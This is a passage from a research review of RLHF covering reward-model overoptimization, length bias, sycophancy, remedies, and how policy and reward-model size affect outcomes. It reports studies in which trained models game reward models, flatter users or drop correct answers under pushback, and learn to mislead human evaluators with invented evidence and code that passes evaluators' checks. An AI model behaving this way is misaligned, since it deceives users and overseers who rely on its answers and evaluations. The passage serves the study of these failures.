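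This peak grew in proportion to √(ln M), plus a constant. The fit explained 97% to 99% of the variation with noise-free labels and about 95% to 96% with noisy ones. Growth in proportion to M or √M fit much worse. The evidence for the square root is weaker, because plain ln M fit the smallest proxy about equally well (99.0% against 99.2%) and did slightly better with noisy labels. The curves had two free coefficients, so the experiments test the shape of the law but not the exact ceiling. Aouad and colleagues either selected from existing answers or reweighted them to imitate the ideal result of reinforcement learning, without training a policy or using human labels.

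### Longer answers

The curves show how much quality is lost but not which features of an answer a policy exploits. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that a reward model compresses many qualities into one number, so very different answers can get the same score. In their account, training then favors whichever high-scoring features are easiest to produce, and adding length or polite agreement is easier than reasoning better. This explanation helps organize the evidence, but it does not predict which feature will dominate in a given system.

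Length is the best-measured example. Stiennon and colleagues asked labelers to improve summaries with small edits, then checked whether the reward model scored the edited version higher. When the edit shortened the summary, their larger reward model scored the edited version higher only 62.6% of the time, while a separate group of people preferred it 76.4% of the time.

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of PPO's improvement came from length. They trained 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models on three datasets. WebGPT has human comparisons of long answers to questions, Stack has technical questions with preferences based on upvotes, and RLCD has conversations with automatically generated preferences. They sorted answers into groups of similar length and compared rewards before and after PPO within each group, where any gain must come from something other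 than length.

They also replaced the reward model with a formula that gave the highest reward to answers of a chosen length and ignored their content. As a further check, they drew eight answers from the SFT model and kept the longest. Language models that simulate human annotators judged the results.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens before PPO | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
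| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over SFT, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over SFT, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate over SFT, longest of 8 answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

A reward based only on length did about as well as a reward model trained on preferences. This can't be explained entirely by a bias the simulated judges may have toward long answers, because on WebGPT and RLCD the longest of eight answers did much worse than the answers from length-only PPO, despite being longer. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty kept the policy from padding answers with repetition, so the policy had to add descriptive detail instead. Without the penalty, length-only PPO had a win rate of just 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD.

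The data was much less biased toward longer answers than the trained policies were. The preferred answer was the longer one in 56% of WebGPT pairs, 60% of Stack pairs and 63% of RLCD pairs. The reward models learned little from most pairs and made confident predictions on a few, and those predictions tended to favor the longer answer. When a confident prediction was wrong, it had usually favored the longer answer. These results come from small models and fairly weak reward models (the one for WebGPT was right 61.5% of the time), so the percentages should not be applied to current systems.

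### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants praised the same poem or argument more if the user said they liked it. They also backed down when mildly challenged. GPT-4 correctly named China as the largest producer of rice in 2020, but after the user wrote "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", it apologized and changed its answer to India. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by as much as 27%, in the case of Llama 2.

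Sharma and colleagues tested whether human preferences encourage this, using 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's public helpfulness data. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more assertive, and a statistical model used these features to predict which answer the labelers chose. It was right 71.3% of the time, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features. But no single feature changed the probability of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, and labelers also favored truthful answers.

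As the researchers optimized answers more strongly against the reward model used for Claude 2, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased. The preference data therefore encourage agreement modestly, which does not obviously explain sycophancy as extreme as Claude 1.3's.

Newer evidence places much of the cause of sycophancy earlier in training. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three tests on three open model families, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, after every training stage. The first test comes from Perez and colleagues (2022), who found that dialogue models echo users' stated views. In this test, a user describes their background and beliefs, then asks which of two positions the model supports. The second measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user argues against it, and the third measures excessive reassurance in personal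 advice. The table gives the average percentage of sycophantic answers across the three families.

| Test | Base | SFT | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Echoing opinions | 72 | 85 | 89 | 93 |
| Abandoning correct answers | 68 | 55 | 52 | 52 |
| Reassurance in personal advice | 47 | 78 | 79 | 78 |

Preference training raised the score in only four of nine cases, by an average of 4.2 points. The largest late increase came from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which do not depend on anyone's approval of the answer. OLMo 3 echoed opinions 82% of the time after preference training and 94% of the time after this later stage.

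These results are evidence against the simple account that human approval creates sycophancy. They are weaker evidence about InstructGPT's method, because all three model families were trained with DPO or a related algorithm instead of PPO with a reward model. Demonstrations can also carry preferences indirectly. If a chatbot trained on human feedback wrote some of them, a model fine-tuned on them would learn that chatbot's habits.

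*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) studied 13 checkpoints from five model lineages. Dropping a stated answer when the user objects was largely absent from base models but present in every post-trained one. When the objection named an alternative, most post-trained models dropped firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. The base-model finding conflicts with Yang and colleagues' 68%, perhaps because base models are not trained for conversation and their replies to an objection are hard to score. Yang and colleagues conclude that sycophancy arises mainly in pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, and that preference training plays a secondary role. Yao and colleagues' results link one form of sycophancy, dropping an answer under objection, to post-training in general.

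Sycophancy can also reach released products. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, because the model had become too flattering to be reliable, according to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026). *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) cites two OpenAI posts about the episode, including *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. The withdrawal alone does not show which part of the training was responsible.

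### Persuasive wrong answers

Gao and colleagues could assume that their gold labels were right. With human labelers, a policy may learn to make wrong answers look right. The labelers' approval then rises along with the proxy reward, and researchers can't detect the problem from either measure.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this on two tasks with known correct answers. In one, a 7-billion-parameter model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. An evaluator then had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the other, a 7-billion-parameter coding model wrote a program, and an evaluator had ten minutes to judge whether it worked. The evaluators were 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience, and they earned more for correct judgments.

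They trained the question-answering model with PPO against two reward models. One was trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, and the other on people's judgments of arguments on the same kind of task. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem, because evaluators in a pilot study had relied on two or three simple tests of their own. None of these rewards was designed to encourage deception.

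| Task and reward | Change in approval (points) | Wrong answers accepted before PPO | Wrong answers accepted after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, judgments of arguments | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. With the reward model trained on judgments of arguments, evaluators' overall error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than random guessing. Evaluators used the full three minutes on questions both before and after PPO and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they had not become careless.

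Before PPO, the model's arguments for wrong answers were often inconsistent or irrelevant. Afterward, they were coherent and cited more convincing evidence, some of it invented. One argument included made-up statistics about the economic benefits of open-access publishing, and the evaluator cited the statistics as a reason to agree. The model's programs also became harder to read and more likely to pass evaluators' own tests despite being wrong. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set of tests, compared with 58.3% of the full set for the original model's program.

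As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models directly on correctness. These models gave more correct answers, and their wrong answers misled evaluators far less often, so the fault was in the reward, not in PPO. The short time limits probably made evaluators easier to mislead, and better tools might also help them. But the limits are realistic for preference data, since anonymous volunteers on a voting site may spend only a minute on each judgment.

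### Remedies and their measured effect

Singhal and colleagues tried several ways of controlling length, and none worked on all three datasets. With a length penalty, PPO failed to improve its reward on WebGPT and Stack. On RLCD, the penalty shortened answers, but judges preferred them to standard PPO's only 44% of the time. Tripling the KL penalty shortened answers on WebGPT and Stack, but the resulting model's win rate against standard PPO was 43% to 45% on all three datasets.

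Changing the comparison data produced the best single result. The researchers removed pairs until longer and shorter answers were preferred equally often. On Stack, the resulting policy wrote answers of 148 tokens instead of 257 and beat standard PPO 57% of the time. But on RLCD the same method won only 44% of the time, and on WebGPT the reward model's accuracy dropped to 52.6%, close to chance.

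*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that DPO and similar methods, which do not use a separate reward model, also overoptimize. With GPT-4's judgments as the gold standard, these methods' win rates follow the same formula that Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning. Adding a length correction to the training objective changed the trade-off between win rate and KL divergence, but did not prevent overoptimization and may have made it worse. Smaller models, and models with a smaller KL budget, relied more on length.

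An ensemble uses several reward models and lowers the reward when they disagree, for example by using the lowest score. This should help with errors that differ between the models, but is less likely to help with errors they share. Reward models trained on the same comparisons will probably all learn that labelers like long answers. This fits the conclusion of a 2023 study by Eisenstein and colleagues, cited by Aouad and colleagues, that ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it.

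Collecting new comparisons as the policy changes addresses the cause more directly, because it brings the new answers into the reward model's training data. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. If developers cover a total distance d in k equal rounds and train a new reward model for each, the gold reward becomes

R(d) = d(α − β ln d + β ln k)

With α = 1, β = 0.5 and d = 4, a single round gives a gold reward of 1.2, and four rounds give 4. This estimate assumes that the distances add up and that each new reward model is as good as the last. Gao and colleagues did not test the estimate, and they expect it to fail if the rounds become too short.

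New human labels are expensive, and R2M, the updating method of Huang and colleagues described earlier, does not need them. With Llama 3 8B, R2M raised the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 to 34.5%, from 28.4% with ordinary RLOO training, and made answers 8% shorter. The reward model's accuracy on a test set of human-preference-style comparisons rose from 72.3% to 78.6%.

R2M gives the reward model the policy's internal vectors as extra input, and these seem essential. When Huang and colleagues replaced them with random noise, the corrected win rate fell to 25.4%, below that of ordinary training. When they updated only the reward model's last layer, using its own scores and no information from the policy, the win rate for Reddit summaries fell from 75.3% to 66.9%, while the full method reached 81.6%. Repeatedly training a reward model on its own rankings can therefore make results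 worse. The tests used small models, with automatic judges for the dialogue task, and they do not show whether R2M would correct a bias that human labelers share.

To reduce sycophancy, Sharma and colleagues placed each conversation given to the reward model inside a dialogue in which the user explicitly asks for truthful answers. Best-of-n sampling then selected more truthful answers than it did without the added dialogue, so the reward model already contained some information about truth that its ordinary scores did not fully reflect. Yang and colleagues found that most of the sycophancy they measured was present before preference training began, so they argue that developers also need to select and edit the data used in earlier training stages.

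Detecting misleading answers after training has proved harder. Wen and colleagues tested a probe of the model's internal activations. Probes of this kind had almost perfectly identified flawed programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them, but the probe did little better than guessing on programs from the model trained with ordinary RLHF.

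## How the size of the trained model changes the result

In the best-known InstructGPT result, labelers preferred answers from the 1.3-billion-parameter version to answers from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on prompts from OpenAI's customers. Ouyang and colleagues found that this held even when they gave GPT-3 a few-shot prompt. Later studies varied the size of the policy more systematically, and their results seem at first to conflict on whether larger models gain more or less from RLHF.

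### A small InstructGPT model against a large GPT-3

The paper's charts show how often labelers preferred each model's outputs to those of a common baseline, the 175-billion-parameter SFT model. Labelers preferred the smallest InstructGPT model to this baseline more often than they preferred GPT-3 to it, whether or not GPT-3's prompt included examples. Held-out labelers also preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at all three sizes (1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters).

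The text of the InstructGPT paper gives no win rate for the small InstructGPT model against the large GPT-3. The win rates of 85% over GPT-3 and 71% over GPT-3 with examples in the prompt are for the largest InstructGPT model. Third-party pages quote win rates for the smaller models that do not appear in the text, so the paper's charts are the better source for comparing sizes.

The result shows which answers labelers preferred, mostly on requests for writing and ideas, not that the small model matched GPT-3 in knowledge or ability. With examples in the prompt, the small model scored lower than GPT-3 on HellaSwag (55.9 vs. 79.1), DROP (23.9 vs. 35.3) and French-to-English translation (27.7 vs. 39.9). Labelers can easily prefer a less capable model that attempts the requested task over a more capable one that often doesn't.

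Size also mattered within the InstructGPT family. The table shows how many points each model gained or lost relative to a GPT-3 model of the same size, with examples in the prompt.

| Test | PPO, 1.3B | PPO, 6B | PPO, 175B | PPO-ptx, 1.3B | PPO-ptx, 6B | PPO-ptx, 175B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, true answers | +23.4 | +36.6 | +47.1 | −1.5 | +25.6 | +42.8 |
| HellaSwag | −2.0 | −0.6 | −3.2 | +0.9 | +1.7 | +2.9 |
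| SQuADv2 | −10.8 | −10.0 | −17.8 | −0.5 | +1.5 | +0.2 |
| DROP | −3.8 | −3.0 | −7.5 | −1.5 | −0.7 | −1.9 |
| French to English | −9.7 | −5.5 | −13.4 | −3.7 | −1.9 | −3.2 |

Larger models gained much more in truthfulness. But with plain PPO, the largest model lost the most on the other four tests. Mixing in pretraining text (PPO-ptx) removed most of the loss at every size.

### What the training cost

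GPT-3's original training took 3,640 petaflop/s-days of computation. For the 175-billion-parameter model, supervised fine-tuning took 4.9 petaflop/s-days, about 0.13% as much, and PPO-ptx took 60, about 1.6%. Because RLHF improved labelers' ratings more than making the model 100 times larger did, Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' natural language tasks, spending more on aligning existing models was at the time more cost-effective than training larger ones.

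The limit matters because the benchmark scores above show what a larger model still provides. The argument also assumes that GPT-3's pretraining is already paid for. The 60 petaflop/s-days exclude the labelers' pay and the experimental runs, though the researchers say these, too, cost a fraction of what OpenAI had spent on GPT-3.

A developer who only needs answers like those the labelers judged can also save computation after training by using the 1.3-billion-parameter model. The computation needed to generate a token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so this model needs less than a hundredth as much as GPT-3. Training it took more computation than its size suggests, because the process used a reward model and a value function with 6 billion parameters each.

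### Anthropic's models, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters

Anthropic published the first broad study of policy size. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained seven models, each about four times as large as the one before.

Crowdworkers held open-ended conversations with a model and chose between two replies at each turn. For the helpfulness data, they asked for help with any text-based task and picked the more helpful and honest reply. For the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke harmful replies and picked the more harmful one. This produced about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons.

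The comparisons came in three batches. The first used a model not yet trained on human feedback, and the second used best-of-n sampling, usually with n = 16. For the third, the team retrained its policies about once a week for five weeks and collected 22,000 comparisons of their replies. In a test with datasets of equal size, crowdworkers preferred a policy trained on a mixture of all three batches to one trained on the first alone. Most of the other experiments used only the first two batches.

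Anthropic chose crowdworkers by the quality of their writing and did not screen them for agreement with researchers. The crowdworkers and researchers agreed on only about 63% of comparisons, a lower rate than in OpenAI's projects.

The team used context distillation instead of the labeler demonstrations used for InstructGPT. This method trains a model to behave without a prompt as it does when the prompt contains sample conversations with a good assistant. The team then ran PPO without the pretraining text used for InstructGPT and with a KL coefficient of 0.001, a twentieth of InstructGPT's. About 137,000 of the training prompts came from the crowdworkers' conversations, and a language model wrote another 369,000.

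Bai and colleagues tested each model on seven benchmarks of knowledge, reading and common sense, including MMLU and HellaSwag. RLHF lowered the average score of the small models, which they call a severe alignment tax. For the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters, RLHF raised the average score when the prompt included no examples and left it about the same when the prompt included examples. TriviaQA was the only benchmark where RLHF did not improve the large models.

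Programming showed the same pattern. The team took models already fine-tuned on Python code and trained them with the same human feedback, which contained almost no code. This made small models worse at writing short Python functions and large models modestly better. The 52-billion-parameter code model did slightly better with a couple of examples in its prompt than it did after RLHF. The team left out results for the 3-billion-parameter model because its training was too unstable.

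Training therefore seems mainly to have made large models readier to treat the prompt as a task, an effect that examples in the prompt can also produce. That would explain why the benefit on the seven benchmarks disappeared when the prompt had examples. It also fits an earlier paper by much the same team, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), which found that modest interventions helped larger models more and did not compromise the performance of large models.

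Two features of the experiment may exaggerate the contrast between small and large models. Nearly all the replies that crowdworkers compared came from 52-billion-parameter models, so the reward model was trained on little text resembling a small policy's output. The multiple-choice questions also listed the options, a format that tends to help large models and hurt small ones.

Crowdworkers' preferences followed a different pattern from the benchmarks. The researchers converted win rates into Elo ratings, in which a given lead always means the same expected win rate. A 200-point lead, for example, corresponds to winning 76% of comparisons. When they plotted ratings against model size, the line for models trained with RLHF ran roughly parallel to the line for their starting models, so RLHF raised the ratings of small and large models by about the same amount.

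For much of training, a policy's reward rose in proportion to the square root of its KL divergence from the starting point. When policies of different sizes were trained and scored with the same reward models, plotting reward against this square root gave roughly parallel lines. Bai and colleagues conjecture that, if this pattern holds generally, a developer could estimate a large model's reward after RLHF by training a small model and adding its gain to the large model's starting score.

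They also varied the size of the reward model. They split the comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, then trained the policy against one and used the other as a check. The two models' scores agreed early in training, but later the score from the model used for training was higher. Larger reward models were more robust to this. When a small policy was trained against a reward model of its own size, a 52-billion-parameter reward model eventually gave its answers low scores.

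Larger reward models were also less affected by the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. Giving harmlessness ten times as much weight in the loss reduced accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% at 13 million parameters but by only 1.5% at 52 billion.

### Smaller gains for larger policies

The main evidence that larger policies gain less from RLHF comes from *Does RLHF Scale?* (2024), by Hou, Du and colleagues. They trained GLM policies with about 9, 32 and 200 billion parameters. With a 32-billion-parameter reward model, RLHF raised the 9-billion-parameter policy's average score by 4.4 percentage points and the 200-billion-parameter policy's by only 1.9. They report that gains also shrank with policy size when they used a 200-billion-parameter reward model.

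These averages cover MATH (competition mathematics), GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and LiveCodeBench (programming). About 60% of the training data was mathematics and code, for which the reward model learned from labels of right and wrong answers. The other 40% was general conversation, for which it learned from preferences. The result is therefore mostly about reasoning and only indirectly about following instructions.

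Hou and colleagues then kept the policy at 9 billion parameters and varied the rest of the training. The table shows PPO results for different numbers of sampled answers per prompt and different reward models. The last column gives the average score on MATH, GPQA, LiveCodeBench, GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) and MMLU.

| Answers per prompt | Reward model | MATH | MMLU | Average of five tests |
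|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | None | 48.2 | 71.4 | 50.7 |
| 4 | 9B | 51.4 | 71.0 | 52.3 |
| 4 | 32B | 53.5 | 70.4 | 53.5 |
| 16 | 9B | 52.8 | 71.1 | 53.0 |
| 16 | 32B | 53.3 | 69.4 | 53.6 |

Most of the benefit of extra answers came from going from one to four. Going from four to sixteen added 0.7 points with the smaller reward model and 0.1 with the larger one. The researchers increased the batch size along with the number of answers to keep the number of updates the same, so some of the early benefit may come from larger batches. GRPO came within 0.3 points of PPO in every pairing.

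The larger reward model added 1.2 points with four answers per prompt and 0.6 with sixteen. It helped with reasoning but not with MMLU. On AlignBench, a test of Chinese-language chat, policies trained against the smaller reward model did clearly better, and scores fell markedly with sixteen answers. Hou and colleagues suggest that the larger reward model may have fitted noise in the preference labels. If so, a larger reward model is a safer choice for mathematics than for open-ended requests.

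Training on more prompts did not help much either. Over a run with more than 200,000 prompts, the reward kept rising, but scores on MATH and LiveCodeBench improved quickly and then leveled off. Using the reward model to pick the best of several answers improved results more than training the policy against it, so training did not capture all the gains available from the reward model.

Adding data for the reward model was more effective. Using 11,000 mathematics questions, the researchers found that adding new questions helped more than adding solutions to the same ones. They also tried labeling each step of a solution by how often continuations from that step reached the right answer. In mathematics, this worked better than labeling only the final answer, but the advantage was inconsistent on GPQA and LiveCodeBench, for which they had no step labels. They therefore used reward models trained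 on final-answer labels in the policy experiments.

### Gaining less or starting higher

The three studies changed the size of the policy under different conditions.

| Study | Policy sizes | Reward model | What happened as policies grew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues | 1.3B to 175B | 6B | Truthfulness gained more, and plain PPO did the most damage to other scores at 175B |
| Bai and colleagues | 13M to 52B | 52B, or the policy's own size | Benchmark losses turned into gains, while the gain in preference stayed about the same |
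| Hou and colleagues | 9B to 200B | 32B or 200B | Gains in reasoning shrank |

Much of the apparent conflict between the last two studies comes from their starting points. Bai and colleagues compared RLHF models with base models that had never been trained to answer requests, so their benchmark gains include learning to respond at all. Hou and colleagues started from SFT models that could already do this. The Anthropic benchmarks also mainly measured side effects on tasks outside the feedback data, whereas the GLM models were tested on the kinds of problem they had trained on. Both trends can be right, since Hou's smallest policy has 9 billion parameters, close to the size at which the benchmark losses in Anthropic's models disappeared.

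InstructGPT's results are harder to reconcile with Anthropic's finding, because the largest model's benchmark scores fell the most with plain PPO. Differences between the tests probably explain part of this. SQuADv2, DROP and translation require written answers, so a change of style lowers the score. Most of Anthropic's benchmarks were multiple choice, and TriviaQA, the one where scores did not improve, also requires written answers. OpenAI had also tuned the 175-billion-parameter policy less carefully than the smaller ones.

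A larger model may gain fewer points because it has fewer errors left to correct, but the 200-billion-parameter policy probably gained less even in proportion to its remaining errors. The 9-billion-parameter GLM policy started with an average of about 32% on the three reasoning tests, so its gain of 4.4 points removed about 6.5% of its errors. The larger policy gained 1.9 points, and it would have had to start at about 71% for that to be an equal share. That seems high for a 2024 model on tests this difficult.

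Hou and colleagues suspect that larger policies gain less because reward models are inaccurate. A strong policy's mistakes are likely to be subtler, and the policy can learn little from a reward model that misses them. Making the reward model as large as the policy would not necessarily fix this, since it would be trained on the same labels. The larger policy in Gao and colleagues' overoptimization experiments also gained less than the smaller one.

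RLHF can still substantially improve large models' answers, as judged by people. Labelers strongly preferred the answers of InstructGPT's largest policy to GPT-3's, even though that policy was 29 times the size of its reward model. For Anthropic's models, the gain in crowdworkers' ratings hardly depended on model size, although benchmark results depended heavily on it.

### How much training a larger model needs

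Another way to study size is to fix the result and measure how much training each model needs to reach it. Canale does this in a preregistered study from October 2026, meaning that the analysis and decision rules were public before the results were in. The study calls the required effort the alignment burden and models it as a power law:

B(N) = a × N^α

Here N is the number of parameters, and B is the computation needed to bring a model to a fixed safety target. If α is below 1, B grows more slowly than N. Training on one example takes computation proportional to N, so α = 1 means that models of every size need the same number of examples.

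The experiment used seven Qwen2.5 base models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and did not involve RLHF. Canale trained a small set of added parameters on examples of the desired behavior and counted how many examples it took to reach each target. The model answered two-choice questions, and a run counted as successful only if accuracy on MMLU stayed within 2 points of its starting value.

| Behavior | Target | Estimated α | Interval |
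|---|---|---|---|
| False answers on TruthfulQA | At most 10% | −0.05 | −0.58 to 0.33 |
| Risky stated dispositions, such as power-seeking | At most 5% | 0.48 | 0.30 to 0.65 |
| Agreeing with the user's stated view | At most 55% | 0.89 | 0.52 to 1.27 |

The number of examples needed scales with model size to the power α − 1, so doubling a model's size cut that number by about half for false answers (2^−1.05 ≈ 0.48) and by about 30% for risky dispositions. The interval for α includes 1 for agreement with the user, so the study could not classify that behavior, although larger untrained models agreed more often.

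Much of the large models' advantage in the false-answer result came from their lower starting rates. Before any correction, the smallest model chose false answers 53% of the time and the largest only 12%, just above the target. Canale also tried a relative target of halving each model's starting rate. Measured in the same way, α then rose from 0.09 to 0.57, with an interval that reached 1.00.

Risky dispositions provide a cleaner test, because the starting rate was between 37% and 48% at every size, with no clear trend. Using the relative target changed the exponent only from 0.48 to 0.44. On this measure, larger models did learn a correction from fewer examples.

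But most of this advantage came from comparing small models with medium-sized ones. Canale estimated a local exponent of 0.99 at 72 billion parameters, which would mean almost no further saving in examples. In a replication on Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the result for dispositions depended on the smallest model, which lost too much general ability during training to reach the target.

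Canale also proves that whenever the effort is a sum of power laws with different exponents, a curve fitted to small models underestimates the growth for large ones. Suppose the effort is 10 × N^0.5 + N, where N is model size in arbitrary units. The first term is ten times the second at N = 1, the two are equal at N = 100, and the second is ten times the first at N = 10,000. A curve fitted near N = 1 would have an exponent of about 0.55, but the total eventually grows in proportion to N.

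Bai and colleagues gave a similar warning in 2022. Anyone who had studied only their smaller models would have concluded that RLHF damages general ability. Canale makes no claim about current frontier models. Many of these use only some of their parameters for each token, so they are hard to place on a scale of parameter counts.

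## How the size of the reward model changes the result

A reward model is usually needed only during training, so a larger one increases the compute needed for training but not for running the finished policy. OpenAI chose a fairly small reward model for InstructGPT. Larger ones have mostly done better in later experiments, although how a reward model is trained often matters more than its size.

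### InstructGPT's single reward model

InstructGPT used a 6-billion-parameter reward model for every policy size. A 175-billion-parameter version could reach a lower loss on held-out comparisons, but its unstable training made it a poor starting point for the value function. The 6-billion-parameter models trained stably across a wide range of learning rates and, in preliminary experiments, led to equally strong policies.

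Saving compute was another reason to use a smaller reward model. The largest policy and its reference model had 350 billion parameters between them, and the reward model and value function added 12 billion. If the reward model and value function had each had 175 billion parameters, the total would have nearly doubled, to 700 billion. For the smallest policy, the total would have risen from about 15 billion to about 353 billion.

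Training all the policies against the same reward model also made them easier to compare, but InstructGPT's main results therefore provide no evidence about how large a reward model should be.

### What size adds to accuracy

In OpenAI's earlier summarization project, Stiennon and colleagues measured how accuracy depends on size by training seven reward models, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy on held-out comparisons by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8. If those rates held throughout, the eightfold increase in data added about 3 points and the eightyfold increase in size about 11. When trained on all 64,000 comparisons, the 6.7-billion-parameter model approached the accuracy of a single person.

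The larger reward model was also more sensitive to details. In the test with small edits described earlier, people preferred the improved summary 84.1% of the time. The 6.7-billion-parameter model scored it higher 82.8% of the time, and the 1.3-billion-parameter model did so 79.4% of the time. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the larger model scored the original higher 97.2% of the time and the smaller one 92.9%.

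These figures describe reward models' predictions on fixed pairs, not the policies trained with them. Gao and colleagues did train policies and found larger reward models harder to exploit, but their largest reward model had 3 billion parameters and learned from another model's labels.

### From 7 to 72 billion parameters

In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues at Nvidia (2025) tested much larger reward models. They built reward models of 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters from the Qwen2.5 family and used each one to train the same 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with the same RLHF recipe.

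The largest reward model produced the best policy on ArenaHard with style control. ArenaHard uses a language model to judge answers to difficult user requests, and style control corrects the scores for features such as length and formatting. The policy trained with the 7-billion-parameter reward model scored much lower after this correction because it had raised its reward mainly by writing longer answers. Answer length was much more stable with the 72-billion-parameter reward model. The policy trained with that model was also about 3% more accurate on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, than the one trained with the smallest reward model. On coding tests, the choice of reward model changed scores by less than 1%.

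The reward models' scores on the original RewardBench rose with size, from 92.0 to 93.2, 93.6 and 95.2. Yet Wang and colleagues found that the highest-scoring reward model did not always train the best policy, although low-scoring models usually trained poor policies. They suspect that differences above 90 mean little on such an easy benchmark, and that resistance to reward hacking matters more. Size alone did not determine the benchmark scores. A reward model built from the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored at most 91.7, below the 7-billion-parameter one built from Qwen2.5.

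Training with the smallest reward model also took more measures to keep stable. With a KL penalty alone, the best policy came at step 350, after which training collapsed. Giving every answer equal weight in the loss, whatever its length, moved the best step to 550, and also compressing the rewards into the range from −1 to 1 moved it to 950. The ArenaHard score rose from 46.6 to 48.7 with the first change and to 50.8 with the second. But the second change lowered the style-controlled score from 46.6 to 45.8, so the extra 400 steps seem to have improved the answers' style more than their substance.

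These measures were unnecessary in a separate test with an 8-billion-parameter policy and the 72-billion-parameter reward model. The policy scored 91.0 without them and 90.0 with them. A large reward model can therefore reduce the work of stabilizing a run, which partly offsets the extra compute it needs.

Strict instruction following got worse even with the largest reward model, which had 72 billion parameters. RLHF against this model raised the 8-billion-parameter policy's ArenaHard score by 20 points but lowered its IFEval score from 70.8 to 50.1. A 14-billion-parameter policy's IFEval score fell from 68.6 to 56.2. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to the reward model, which gave higher scores to qualities that people like even when they conflicted with explicit constraints. They suggest that a large generative reward model might account for both preferences and constraints, but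 they did not test one.

### Size against training and information

In experiments with POLAR, the reward model that compares each answer with a reference, Dou and colleagues used PPO to train four policies against reward models from several series. The table shows the policies' average scores on instruction-following tests. Where a series has two sizes, the score with the smaller reward model comes first.

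| Reward model | InternLM3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 62.7 | 63.4 | 66.1 | 75.5 |
| InternLM2-Reward, 7B and 20B | 64.5, 66.8 | 60.8, 62.9 | 64.1, 68.4 | 75.7, 74.5 |
| Skywork-Reward, 8B and 27B | 63.8, 65.0 | 61.8, 61.7 | 68.0, 69.5 | 79.6, 80.1 |
| WorldPM, 72B | 67.9 | 63.9 | 70.6 | 78.7 |
| POLAR, 1.8B and 7B | 72.7, 73.3 | 65.2, 69.3 | 71.4, 71.2 | 80.3, 80.5 |

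The larger reward model in a series did better in nine of twelve cases, but only two of those gains exceeded 2.5 points. Differences between series were often bigger. POLAR with 1.8 billion parameters beat WorldPM, which is 40 times as large, for all four policies. Part of POLAR's advantage comes from using a reference answer, which the conventional reward models do not use.

The two sizes of the POLAR reward model predicted human preferences about equally well, but the larger one produced a better policy in every case when scores were averaged over all 20 benchmarks. The gain ranged from 0.6 points in two cases to 3.6 points for Llama 3.1.

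*ACE-RL* (2025) reports a similar advantage for better information in long-form writing. Its judge checks explicit constraints instead of giving an overall grade. With a 1.5-billion-parameter policy, doubling an ordinary judge from 4 to 8 billion parameters raised the score on WritingBench, a writing test, from 59.6 to 61.3. Having the 4-billion-parameter judge check constraints instead raised the score to 71.3. Doubling the size of the constraint-checking judge added another 4.4 points, so the larger size helped more when the judge had a clearer task.

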